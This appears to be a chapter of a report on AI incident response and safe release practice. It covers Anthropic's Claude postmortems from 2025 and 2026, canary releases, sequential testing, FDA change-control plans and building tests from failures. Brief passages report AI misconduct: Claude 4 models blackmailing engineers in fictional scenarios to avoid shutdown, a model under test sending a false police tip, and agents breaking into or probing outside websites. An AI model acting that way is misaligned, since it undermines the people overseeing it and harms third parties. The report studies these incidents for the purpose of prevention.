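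Someone also has to rate the severity, which determines how fast the company responds. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the harm in ten reported incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The sample was small and some of the reports were incomplete, but a company should expect its own staff to disagree too. It can reduce disagreement with a fixed rule, such as giving the top rating to any advice that could cause serious injury, even if only one person has complained.

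To reproduce the fault, investigators ask the same question many times under the recorded conditions, then change one condition at a time. If the unsafe answer disappears when they switch search off, the cause probably involves a fetched page. If Release 12 gives the unsafe answer just as often as the new release, something other than the new release probably explains the difference in complaints. If investigators can't reproduce the answer, the user may still be right, because the fault may depend on a server or setting they didn't try.

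The maker can limit further harm, a step called containment, before it finds the cause. For example, it could temporarily have the product answer every question about combining medicines with advice to ask a pharmacist. Staff should first save the logs and the faulty configuration, because a repair can destroy the evidence. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these practices call for preserved evidence, tamper-resistant logs and a root-cause analysis before systems resume operation.

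Security teams have long used a similar sequence of preparation, detection, containment and review. Robert Saul, who manages incident response for Amazon Web Services customers, argues in an abstract for a NIST workshop (2026) that companies need to rethink every phase when an attack targets a model or an agent. A wrong answer about medicines may involve no attacker, so a team that looks only for intruders would not find the cause.

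The maker should notify the people who received the advice, since some may still be taking both medicines. The notice should give the dates, describe the mistake and recommend what to do now. The test team can then add the case to its tests for later releases.

### Claude's three faults in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

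| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | Worse answers from servers meant for very long texts |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku and 12 September for Opus 3 | The likeliest next word sometimes disappeared |

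At first the misrouting affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and this unintentionally increased the misrouting. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a low error rate can affect many frequent users. If 0.8% of conversations were misrouted, someone who started 45 separate conversations would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get poor answers for a whole session while another saw nothing unusual.

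The compiler fault was harder to find. Claude produces each word or part of a word by calculating a probability for every candidate and choosing at random among the likely ones. The model is too large for one chip, so several chips share the work, and their results must match on which candidate is most likely. The compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chips, had made some steps of the calculation more precise than others. As a result, the same values were rounded differently, the chips produced conflicting results about which candidate was most likely, and occasionally the most likely one was dropped altogether.

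Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chips were handling together and whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

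#### Why the usual checks missed them

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, had engineers spot-check it, and released it to a small group first (a canary release). The benchmarks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. By a rough calculation, misrouting at a rate of 0.8% would have lowered a benchmark score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if it had ruined every affected answer. On a 1,000-question test with a score near 80%, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points.

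Spot checks were also unlikely to find the fault. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, an engineer would need to send about 370 independent requests to be 95% sure of reaching a wrong server at least once. Anthropic says less about why the canary releases failed to catch it. A canary group is useful only if the company measures something that the fault changes, and these measures were not sensitive enough. A canary release also tests a single change, but misrouting jumped because a new change acted on a fault that had been live for 24 days.

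Complaints gave an earlier warning, but Anthropic could not easily tell the first ones from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Separate capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August made the complaints harder to interpret. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, mentions these problems in an apology quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). When complaints spiked on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

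Grouping the complaints by platform might have helped staff find the cause. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults didn't affect outside platforms. A much higher complaint rate on Anthropic's own service would have pointed to its servers instead of the models. But to calculate that rate, staff would have needed to know which platform each person used, and people who complain on social media often don't say.

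Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't just open the conversations that people were complaining about online. These limits protect users, and a company can keep them while making it easier for people to submit a faulty conversation.

#### Remedies and notices

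Anthropic replaced the faulty shortcut with a slightly less efficient exact method and added tests for unexpected characters. It promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous quality checks on the live service, and tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. The live checks address the most obvious gap, since a test on a correctly configured server cannot detect misrouting elsewhere.

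Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known result. His criticism is reasonable for the shortcut, because engineers could compare its output with the exact answer. But they would have had to test it under many conditions to catch such an erratic fault. The next section describes further regressions in Claude Code in 2026.

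Anthropic's notices to users were less complete than its postmortem. Anthropic posted the first detailed notice on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began. The notice mentioned a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests but omitted the 16% peak. It listed two resolved faults, neither of which matches the corrupted output that engineers had fixed a week earlier. The full postmortem followed on 17 September. Individual users could not tell from either page whether their own work had been affected, so some could still be running faulty code from August without knowing it.

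### Reporting from outside the company

Anyone can also report harm publicly to the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative. It includes alleged harms and near harms, so an entry does not prove that harm occurred. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the database and the monitor probably share many sources. If both counts rise, a single increase in news coverage may explain it.

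Outsiders can rarely establish a cause from these records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly contain high-level information and that outsiders cannot see developers' internal records. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that agents run by a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, had tried to exploit its website. Epoch did not name the models because it had not independently verified which they were.

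Researchers can also look for failures themselves, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did when it tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents. One disclosure can lead to others. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

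### What the counts show

Reported incidents are increasing. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In *AI Incident Roundup*, the database's editor, Atherton (2026), counts 108 entries added between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 between May and July. The database's incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

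These figures are weak evidence of whether AI products are becoming more dangerous. Atherton warns that the clusters in each batch partly reflect what the editors chose to research. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, because Atherton searched for older local reports from there. Some entries describe events from years earlier. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

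The total also depends on what counts as an incident. In September 2026 the OECD's monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, a hazard being an event that could have caused harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) took records from the same monitor, kept only those where an AI system had contributed to actual harm, and merged duplicates. That left 6,129 incidents, and two other databases added 2,872.

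Allmendinger and colleagues then compared 1,901 of these incidents with what the companies involved had told US investors. In their filings, the companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. The 2% does not measure openness in general, because such filings only have to cover risks that matter to investors, and the figure would leave out other disclosures, such as a postmortem on a company's blog.

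California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, which allows a rare check on a public incident database. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents. The two counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). The database was therefore a poor guide even to the trend, although self-driving cars attract a lot of press attention. Bad advice from a chatbot in a private conversation is much less likely to reach a newspaper.

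### What medicine teaches about under-reporting

Doctors and patients have reported suspected drug side effects for decades, but most cases still go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that found under-reporting rates as high as 94%. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Only 4% of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 72% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

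A regulator cannot estimate the true number of cases by multiplying reports by a standard factor, because the right factor depends on the share of cases people report. It is 25 if they report 4% of cases and about 1.4 if they report 72%.

The alternative is to measure what share of problems users report for each product. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports of adverse reactions per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions found in a study that actively looked for them. The maker of the example assistant can do something similar. If reviewers estimate that the assistant gives 100 unsafe answers a day and users complain about two, the reporting rate is 2%. The maker should calculate this rate separately for each subject, because users who can spot a wrong recipe may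 not recognise a wrong medicine dose.

People's reasons for not reporting a reaction to a medicine include not knowing how, finding it difficult, thinking the reaction is minor, and fearing the consequences. A chatbot maker can address the first two by putting a clear report button beside every answer. Makers also have reason to fear the consequences of reporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments try safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. It also recommends that governments require reports of near misses.

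Legal protection cannot speed up the reporting of an incident that the company has not noticed. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October, so most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the incident.

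## Changing a live product: retesting, gradual release and rollback

When engineers repair a fault, they can introduce another. Anthropic's engineers, for example, exposed the compiler fault of August 2025 by removing a workaround they thought they no longer needed. Companies also change their products to save money, speed up answers or add features. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its handbook for engineers who run large services, reports that most of the company's incidents start with the release of new software or a new configuration.

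### What can change while the model stays the same

A company usually announces a new model. It may not announce smaller changes, although they can also alter a chatbot's answers.

| What changes | How it affects the answers | What could happen to the example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model follows new instructions, sometimes at the expense of old ones | Told to be brief, it leaves out a warning about alcohol |
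| Default settings | Most users keep whatever the company chose | It spends less time reasoning about a hard question |
| Memory | Past conversations influence new ones | It keeps encouraging a diet the user gave up in March |
| Caching (storing processed text for reuse) | The model may receive an incomplete or outdated conversation | It forgets an allergy mentioned an hour ago |
| Routing | A different model or server answers | On busy evenings, a smaller model handles medical questions |
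| Filters | More or fewer answers get through | A looser filter lets a starvation diet pass |
| The supplier's model | The supplier updates it without notice | It stops following an instruction it had followed for months |

Users may be unable to see such a change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes complaints on Reddit that Claude Code was passing subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expected. This was visible only in the detailed logs. One user pointed out that a person working alongside the agent will notice poor work and correct it, while an automated process may carry the mistake through several more tasks before it is caught.

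A company that buys its model from a supplier can't avoid change by leaving its own product alone. Badagi and colleagues say that suppliers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release. They consider regular retesting the only reliable defence against unannounced updates. They recommend running the full set of prompt tests at least daily and flagging any prompt whose score falls by more than 5% in a week.

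### Deciding what to retest

The evidence register described earlier shows staff which old results a change puts in doubt, but they also have to decide which tests to run next. Under the scheme Badagi and colleagues propose, a new model version triggers every test of every prompt, and the company can't deploy it until results on the basic tests return to their previous level. A change to one prompt triggers tests of that prompt and of any others that depend on it.

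Those dependencies are easy to overlook because one question may pass through several prompts. The first might check whether the question is safe, the second classify it, the third rewrite it as a web search, the fourth write the answer and the fifth format it. If an engineer edits the search prompt, the assistant may fetch worse pages and give a worse answer, even though the prompt that writes the answer hasn't changed.

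The maker would do better to class a change by the claims it could affect than by the length of the edit. An engineer might class one added line in the system prompt as a patch, but if the line asks for shorter answers, it could affect every warning the assistant gives. That line would therefore call for new medical and dieting tests, unlike a new button colour. California law adds its own category, the "substantial modification".

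Badagi and colleagues also advise changing one thing at a time. They think the riskiest case is releasing a new model and new prompts together after testing only the combination. Suppose the new model raises a score by four points and a new prompt lowers it by three. The combined test shows a gain of one point, so nobody looks for the loss. Testing the new model with the old prompts first would reveal it. This takes longer, and the old prompts may not suit the new model, but the team learns which change caused which effect.

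### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In March 2026 users began to complain that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. None of these changes affected the API, so a researcher testing the same models through the API would not have found the problem.

| Change | Dates | Models affected | What users noticed |
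|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent work |
| Deletion of old reasoning after a break | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints together suggested a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but, as in 2025, had trouble distinguishing the first reports from the usual variation in feedback.

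#### The default setting

Claude Code lets users choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning. More effort generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium and explained why in a message inside the product.

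Anthropic's tests had already shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results, though it was much faster on most tasks. The company misjudged whether users would accept this loss. When they complained, it made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. On 7 April it restored the higher setting, and it now calls the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff". Asking a few hundred users to try both settings might have prevented this mistake, but a better test of the model would not have.

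#### The lost reasoning

As Claude works, its reasoning stays in the conversation so that it can later see why it made an edit. The service also keeps a processed copy of the conversation for a while, a technique called prompt caching, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every message. If a user takes a break of more than an hour, the copy expires, and the service has to reprocess the whole conversation when the next message arrives. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, quoted by InfoQ, said that in an extreme case that one message could use up a significant share of a user's allowance.

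On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept only its latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from the current turn. It kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions.

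The change was meant to save users money, but it also made some sessions more expensive. After the deletions, later requests no longer matched the stored copy, so the service had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One involved message queuing on the servers and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning and also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

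Some customers return to idle sessions every day, although Anthropic calls such sessions a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) reports having 11 of them open and estimates spending more time prompting in them than in recent ones. A company can use its logs to measure what share of sessions people resume after an hour, and give those sessions a similar share of its tests.

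Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated review tool. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but missed it with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the test covered one bug that the company already knew about, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the tool raises.

#### The length limit

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps with hard problems but costs more. While preparing to release it, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. Anthropic then released the line and the model together on 16 April, the combination that Badagi and colleagues consider the riskiest.

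During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, a method called ablation. They also ran a broader set of evaluations than before, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the length limit on 20 April.

One bad result among many evaluations can be due to chance, as with the 40 blocking tests described earlier. Here the drop appeared with both models, so chance is a less likely explanation. Removing the line was also easy, so Anthropic was right to act without waiting for more certainty.

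Ablation can miss the effect of lines that do the same thing. If two lines both ask for brevity, removing either one may change little, because the model still follows the other. Anthropic says the length limit caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, so engineers would also need to test some lines in groups.

#### Outside evidence and new controls

Stella Laurenzo, a user, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, it showed that Claude had become more likely to start editing without researching the problem first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The postmortem does not confirm every claim in the analysis, but the symptoms fit the three causes. The analysis also suggests that a company could monitor how often its agent reads a file before editing it, which does not require judging whether the resulting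 code is good.

Anthropic promised several new controls:

- More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with further ablations.
- Engineers will restrict instructions written for one model to that model.
- Any change that might make Claude less intelligent will have a gradual release and a soak period, during which staff watch it before going further.
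- The code review tool will have access to more of the related code.

The controls on the system prompt directly address the length limit. The remedy for the lost reasoning is less certain, because staff had missed that bug in the public version too. The most direct check would be to leave a session idle for an hour and then resume it, but Anthropic's list does not include that test.

### How many trials it takes to detect a small loss

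A loss of three points is easy to miss. Suppose the old version of a coding agent passes 80% of tasks and the new one 77%. The tester wants a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and an 80% chance of detecting the loss when it is real. The number of independent trials for each version is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, the formula gives about 2,940 trials per version, or 5,880 in total. A test of 500 tasks per version would detect the loss only about 21% of the time.

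Anthropic doesn't say whether its 3% drop was in percentage points. If the score fell by 3% of its value, from 80% to 77.6%, a tester would need about 4,550 trials per version to detect the drop.

A tester can use fewer tasks by giving both versions the same ones and comparing the results task by task, because tasks that both versions pass or both fail add no noise to the comparison. If the versions get different results on only 10% of tasks, about 870 tasks are enough to detect a three-percentage-point drop in the pass rate.

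### Releasing to a small group first

In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. Google recommends starting with a very small group and watching for a few clear signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. If the rates of these look normal, engineers enlarge the group and examine measures that need more data. They run one canary at a time, because two can interfere with each other.

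Staff have to record results separately for each version. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1%. If a new version of the example assistant received 1% of traffic and gave unsafe answers at twice the usual rate, the daily total would rise from 100 to 101, far too little to set off either of the alarms described earlier.

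Google also warns against replacing the whole system and comparing this week's results with last week's. People use a service differently at weekends, and the example assistant gets more medical questions in flu season. When two groups run at the same time, the season affects both. The maker should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to a group. Otherwise, what the new version told a user on Monday could affect what that user says to the old version on Tuesday.

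#### Waiting for rare faults

With a 1% canary, the new version of the example assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day. At the stated limit it gives about one unsafe answer a day, and at double that rate it gives two. Even if reviewers find every unsafe answer, two in a single day don't show that the version is over the limit, because a version exactly at the limit gives two or more on 26% of days.

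Over ten days, reviewers would expect to find 10 unsafe answers if the rate were at the limit and 20 if it were double the limit. They could decide to reverse the release if they found 16 or more. A version at the limit would reach 16 by chance just under 5% of the time, and a version at double the limit would reach it 84% of the time. The maker therefore has to wait about ten days for a reasonably reliable result, even if the classifier catches every unsafe answer. If it catches only 90%, the wait is about 11 days.

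For this kind of fault, a larger canary saves time without increasing the harm. With 10% of traffic, the maker gathers the same evidence in one day. The maker needs 100,000 conversations with either canary, so a version that doubles the rate of unsafe answers gives about ten more of them than the old version would have.

The small group limits the harm from a severe fault. If the new version gave an unsafe answer in one of every 100 conversations, users would get about four an hour with a 1% canary and about 40 an hour with 10% of traffic. An alert team could stop the 1% release on the first morning. The maker could start with 1% for a day to rule out a disaster, then move to 10% to look for subtler faults. This works only if somebody is checking for unsafe answers, because monitoring crashes and failed requests would not reveal them.

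### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

People running an experiment rarely wait until the end to check the results. Two groups with the same product will still differ a little by chance, and the difference drifts up and down as data arrive. A standard test set to a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only if the tester looks once, at a time fixed in advance. A tester who looks every day and stops at the first significant result will sometimes act on chance differences that would have disappeared by the end. With ten evenly spaced looks, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 19%.

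This risk rises the more often people check the results. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which people chose between imaginary political candidates at random, so no feature of a candidate had any effect. Tests ran after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. A standard test wrongly found an effect at some point in about 35% of the simulations, seven times its nominal rate of 5%. A test designed for constant checking did so in fewer than 5%.

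Such tests, called sequential tests, require stronger evidence at each look so that the total risk stays within the limit. With ten looks, for example, a tester might react only to a difference that chance would produce about 1% of the time at a single look, instead of 5%.

For the canary, the maker could use a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares how likely the results are if the rate of unsafe answers is at the limit and if it is double the limit. Each unsafe answer adds one point to a score, because one is twice as likely at any moment at the doubled rate. Each day that passes subtracts 1.44 points, because a day without unsafe answers is less likely at the doubled rate. Staff reverse the release if the score reaches 4, when the results are 16 (2⁴) times as likely at the doubled rate, and widen it if the score falls to −2.25.

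Staff can check this score as often as they like. A version at the limit triggers a reversal at most 5% of the time, and a version with a doubled rate passes about one time in five. The decision takes about five days on average instead of ten, though it can take much longer. A maker that considers one in five too many can lower the second boundary and wait longer before widening the release.

#### Open-ended tests and fixed deadlines

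Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, brought this approach to A/B testing with measures of significance that stay valid whenever the user decides to stop the test. These measures are more conservative than standard ones. When *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* reanalysed a survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers, the standard method found 24 of 27 effects distinguishable from zero, and the always-valid method found 20, losing the four marginal ones.

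Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Let Them Peek* that an open-ended test wastes evidence when a company has a deadline, because it corrects for checks of the results that nobody will ever make. At Meta, they designed a test with a fixed last day and daily checks planned from day five. At each check, software estimates the chance that the feature would pass on the last day. The team launches the feature if that chance is high enough and abandons it if the chance is low enough.

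The calculation has to account for people who use the product every day, because a second day of data from the same users contains less new information than a day of data from new users. A test that ignores this gives too many false alarms. On about 2,000 past experiments, the method cut the average length from 14 days to about eight. Perini and colleagues accepted a false alarm rate of 10%, and a few experiments could run for up to 17 days.

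They also found that people tend to keep a test running after it has reached its stopping point. If a team should abandon a feature but keeps collecting data, the feature gets extra chances to pass, and the false alarm rate rises again. They would therefore have software carry out the decision. For a chatbot, this makes sense when the decision is to abandon a feature. An automatic launch is riskier because the test tracks only one measure, and users may still be reporting other problems.

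### Harms that short experiments cannot show

An experiment that ends after eight days, or even 14, can't show what happens in the third week. The example assistant could mildly agree with a false belief every evening, as in the first section, and the person might begin to act on it only after the experiment had ended. Emotional dependence, losing touch with friends and the effects of a bad diet could also appear too late to be measured. Memory adds to the problem, because a new memory feature has stored little in its first week.

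Some slow harms can look like success, because companies often count more use as a good result, and a person who is becoming dependent on a chatbot uses it more. The faster a company runs its experiments, the more it relies on such early reactions. Meta's method saves time only on questions that a week of data can answer.

One remedy is a long-term holdout, a small random group that keeps the old version for several months. The maker could ask consenting people in both groups about their sleep, their friendships and the decisions they made on the assistant's advice. The old version would still need urgent safety repairs. By the end, the two versions would differ in dozens of ways, so the maker could learn that six months of changes had made people lonelier without learning which change was responsible. That finding would still be useful because no one-week test could detect the effect.

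### Going back to the old version

A rollback restores the previous version of a product, and is quickest when the company has kept all of that version, including its model, prompt, settings and filters. Google describes a set-up with two full copies of a service, one in use and one in reserve. Engineers install the new release on the reserve copy and move users to it. To roll back, they return users to the original copy. This requires twice the hardware, which is expensive for a large model. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o.

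The maker should decide before the release what will trigger a rollback and who can order one. Google suggests that software pause and reverse a canary release when its error rate differs too much from the rate for other users. In the example assistant, this automatic rollback would suit crashes and garbled text. When answers are flagged as unsafe, a person should check the flags before any rollback, because eleven out of twelve of them are wrong.

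Small releases are easier to reverse. If one release contains a faulty prompt and an important security fix, rolling back removes both. Rolling back can't undo every change. A supplier may have withdrawn the old model, and the new version may have saved false memories about users that the old version will treat as true. The maker has to find and delete those memories separately.

Staff should also check that the change has actually been removed. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in Claude Code's system prompt after Anthropic announced that it had removed the length limit. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the line Anthropic removed, so both accounts may be correct. A public log of prompt changes would have shown whether they were.

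### Approving a range of changes in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect safety. This is slow for software that improves with new data. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can get a set of future changes approved together with the device. The FDA's 2025 version keeps the same structure. A plan has three parts:

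- A description of the changes, which should be few, specific and possible to verify.
- A protocol that sets out the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will install updates and inform users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests keep the risks under control.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without asking again, as long as it follows the protocol. If it departs significantly from the plan, it will probably need new permission, and selling the device without that permission may be illegal.

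In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. A retrained version that meets this condition can go straight into use. In a second scenario, the retrained software also turns out to predict emergencies before they begin. The manufacturer can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan contained no test for it.

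The guidance recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the latest version. If each update were allowed to score one point lower than the one before, performance could fall ten points over ten updates even though every update passed. The comparison with the original prevents this. It would also help with small patches that are left out of the evidence register. The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for rolling back an update.

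Manufacturers have begun to use these plans. The maker of Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, updated it under one. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 of 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan. Regulators elsewhere may follow the FDA, since RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting such plans.

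A general chatbot fits this model less well, because it has no single intended use and there is no agreed way to score most of its answers. The FDA is still working out how to treat medical devices that use generative AI, and in August it asked for comments on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

The maker of the example assistant could still write a plan for narrow, frequent changes. The plan might let staff add websites to the vetted medical sources if the assistant then answers the dosage questions at least as well as both Release 12 and the current version, and if unsafe answers do not rise during a one-day trial on 10% of traffic. Letting the assistant order medicines would need a separate decision. Such a plan depends on good tests. If Anthropic had approved in advance any prompt change that passed its usual evaluations, the length limit of April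 2026 would have qualified.

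## Turning failures into new tests and better training

In the complaint described earlier, the example assistant approved taking a cold medicine with blood pressure tablets, and a pharmacist disagreed. The quickest response is to add that question to the test set and give the assistant the right answer. The next version will pass that test but may still approve the same ingredient under another brand name.

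### From one mistake to a general fault

Investigators need to describe the fault broadly enough to cover related mistakes, but specifically enough to guide anyone writing test cases. For example, "It approved this cold medicine with these tablets" covers only one question, while "it gives bad medical advice" is too vague.

They can find a useful description of the fault by varying the question. Suppose the assistant warns against the combination when the user names the decongestant pseudoephedrine, which can raise blood pressure, but approves it when the user gives only the brand name. The model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it. They can then describe the fault as "when a user gives a brand name, the assistant does not check the ingredients against the user's illnesses and other medicines".

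*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a similar routine at Anthropic. Researchers propose a cause, test it experimentally, try out fixes on an evaluation unlike anything in the training data, and then apply the chosen fix to a full training run while watching for unexpected effects.

They used this routine on Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had caused it as a side effect, or safety training had a gap. The evidence pointed mainly to a gap. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the scenarios the model acted as an agent with tools. The remedy was therefore to add better training material. Either of the other explanations would have required finding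 and removing something harmful.

Finding the causes of failures may become harder. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so investigators learn less from reading what is written. Lindsey's team at Anthropic examines models' internal activity instead, but a company that rents its model from a supplier usually can't do this.

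### Writing test cases and hiding some of them

For the medicine fault, the test team varies the brand, the illness, the language and whether the user is asking on behalf of a parent. In some cases the user mentions the tablets twenty messages before the cold medicine, or in a conversation the previous week, so the assistant has to use its memory. The team also needs safe combinations, for which the right answer is yes, because otherwise an assistant that refused every question about medicines would get a perfect score.

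Say the team writes 60 scenarios with dangerous combinations and 60 with safe ones, each in four wordings. It gives the engineers 40 of each kind and hides the rest. It keeps all four wordings of a scenario together because a new wording of a question the engineers have already seen is barely hidden. Someone outside the repair team keeps the hidden cases and gives the engineers only the scores.

Twenty dangerous scenarios are enough to confirm a large improvement. If the faulty version fails 40% of such scenarios, a new version that is no better would pass all 20 only about once in 27,000 attempts. But a version that passes all 20 could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, so the maker needs monitoring to find out how rare the fault has become.

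### Choosing and checking a fix

The maker can repair the fault in several places. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Fix | What the maker does | Time needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the assistant to identify the ingredients before answering | Hours | The model follows other instructions less well, or forgets this one in long chats |
| Filter | Blocks answers that approve a combination without naming the ingredients | Days | It blocks good answers and misses unusual wordings |
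| Product design | Has software look up both medicines in a database of interactions | Weeks | The database has gaps, or the user leaves out a medicine |
| Training | Teaches the model to check ingredients and explain why | Months | Behaviour changes in unrelated subjects |

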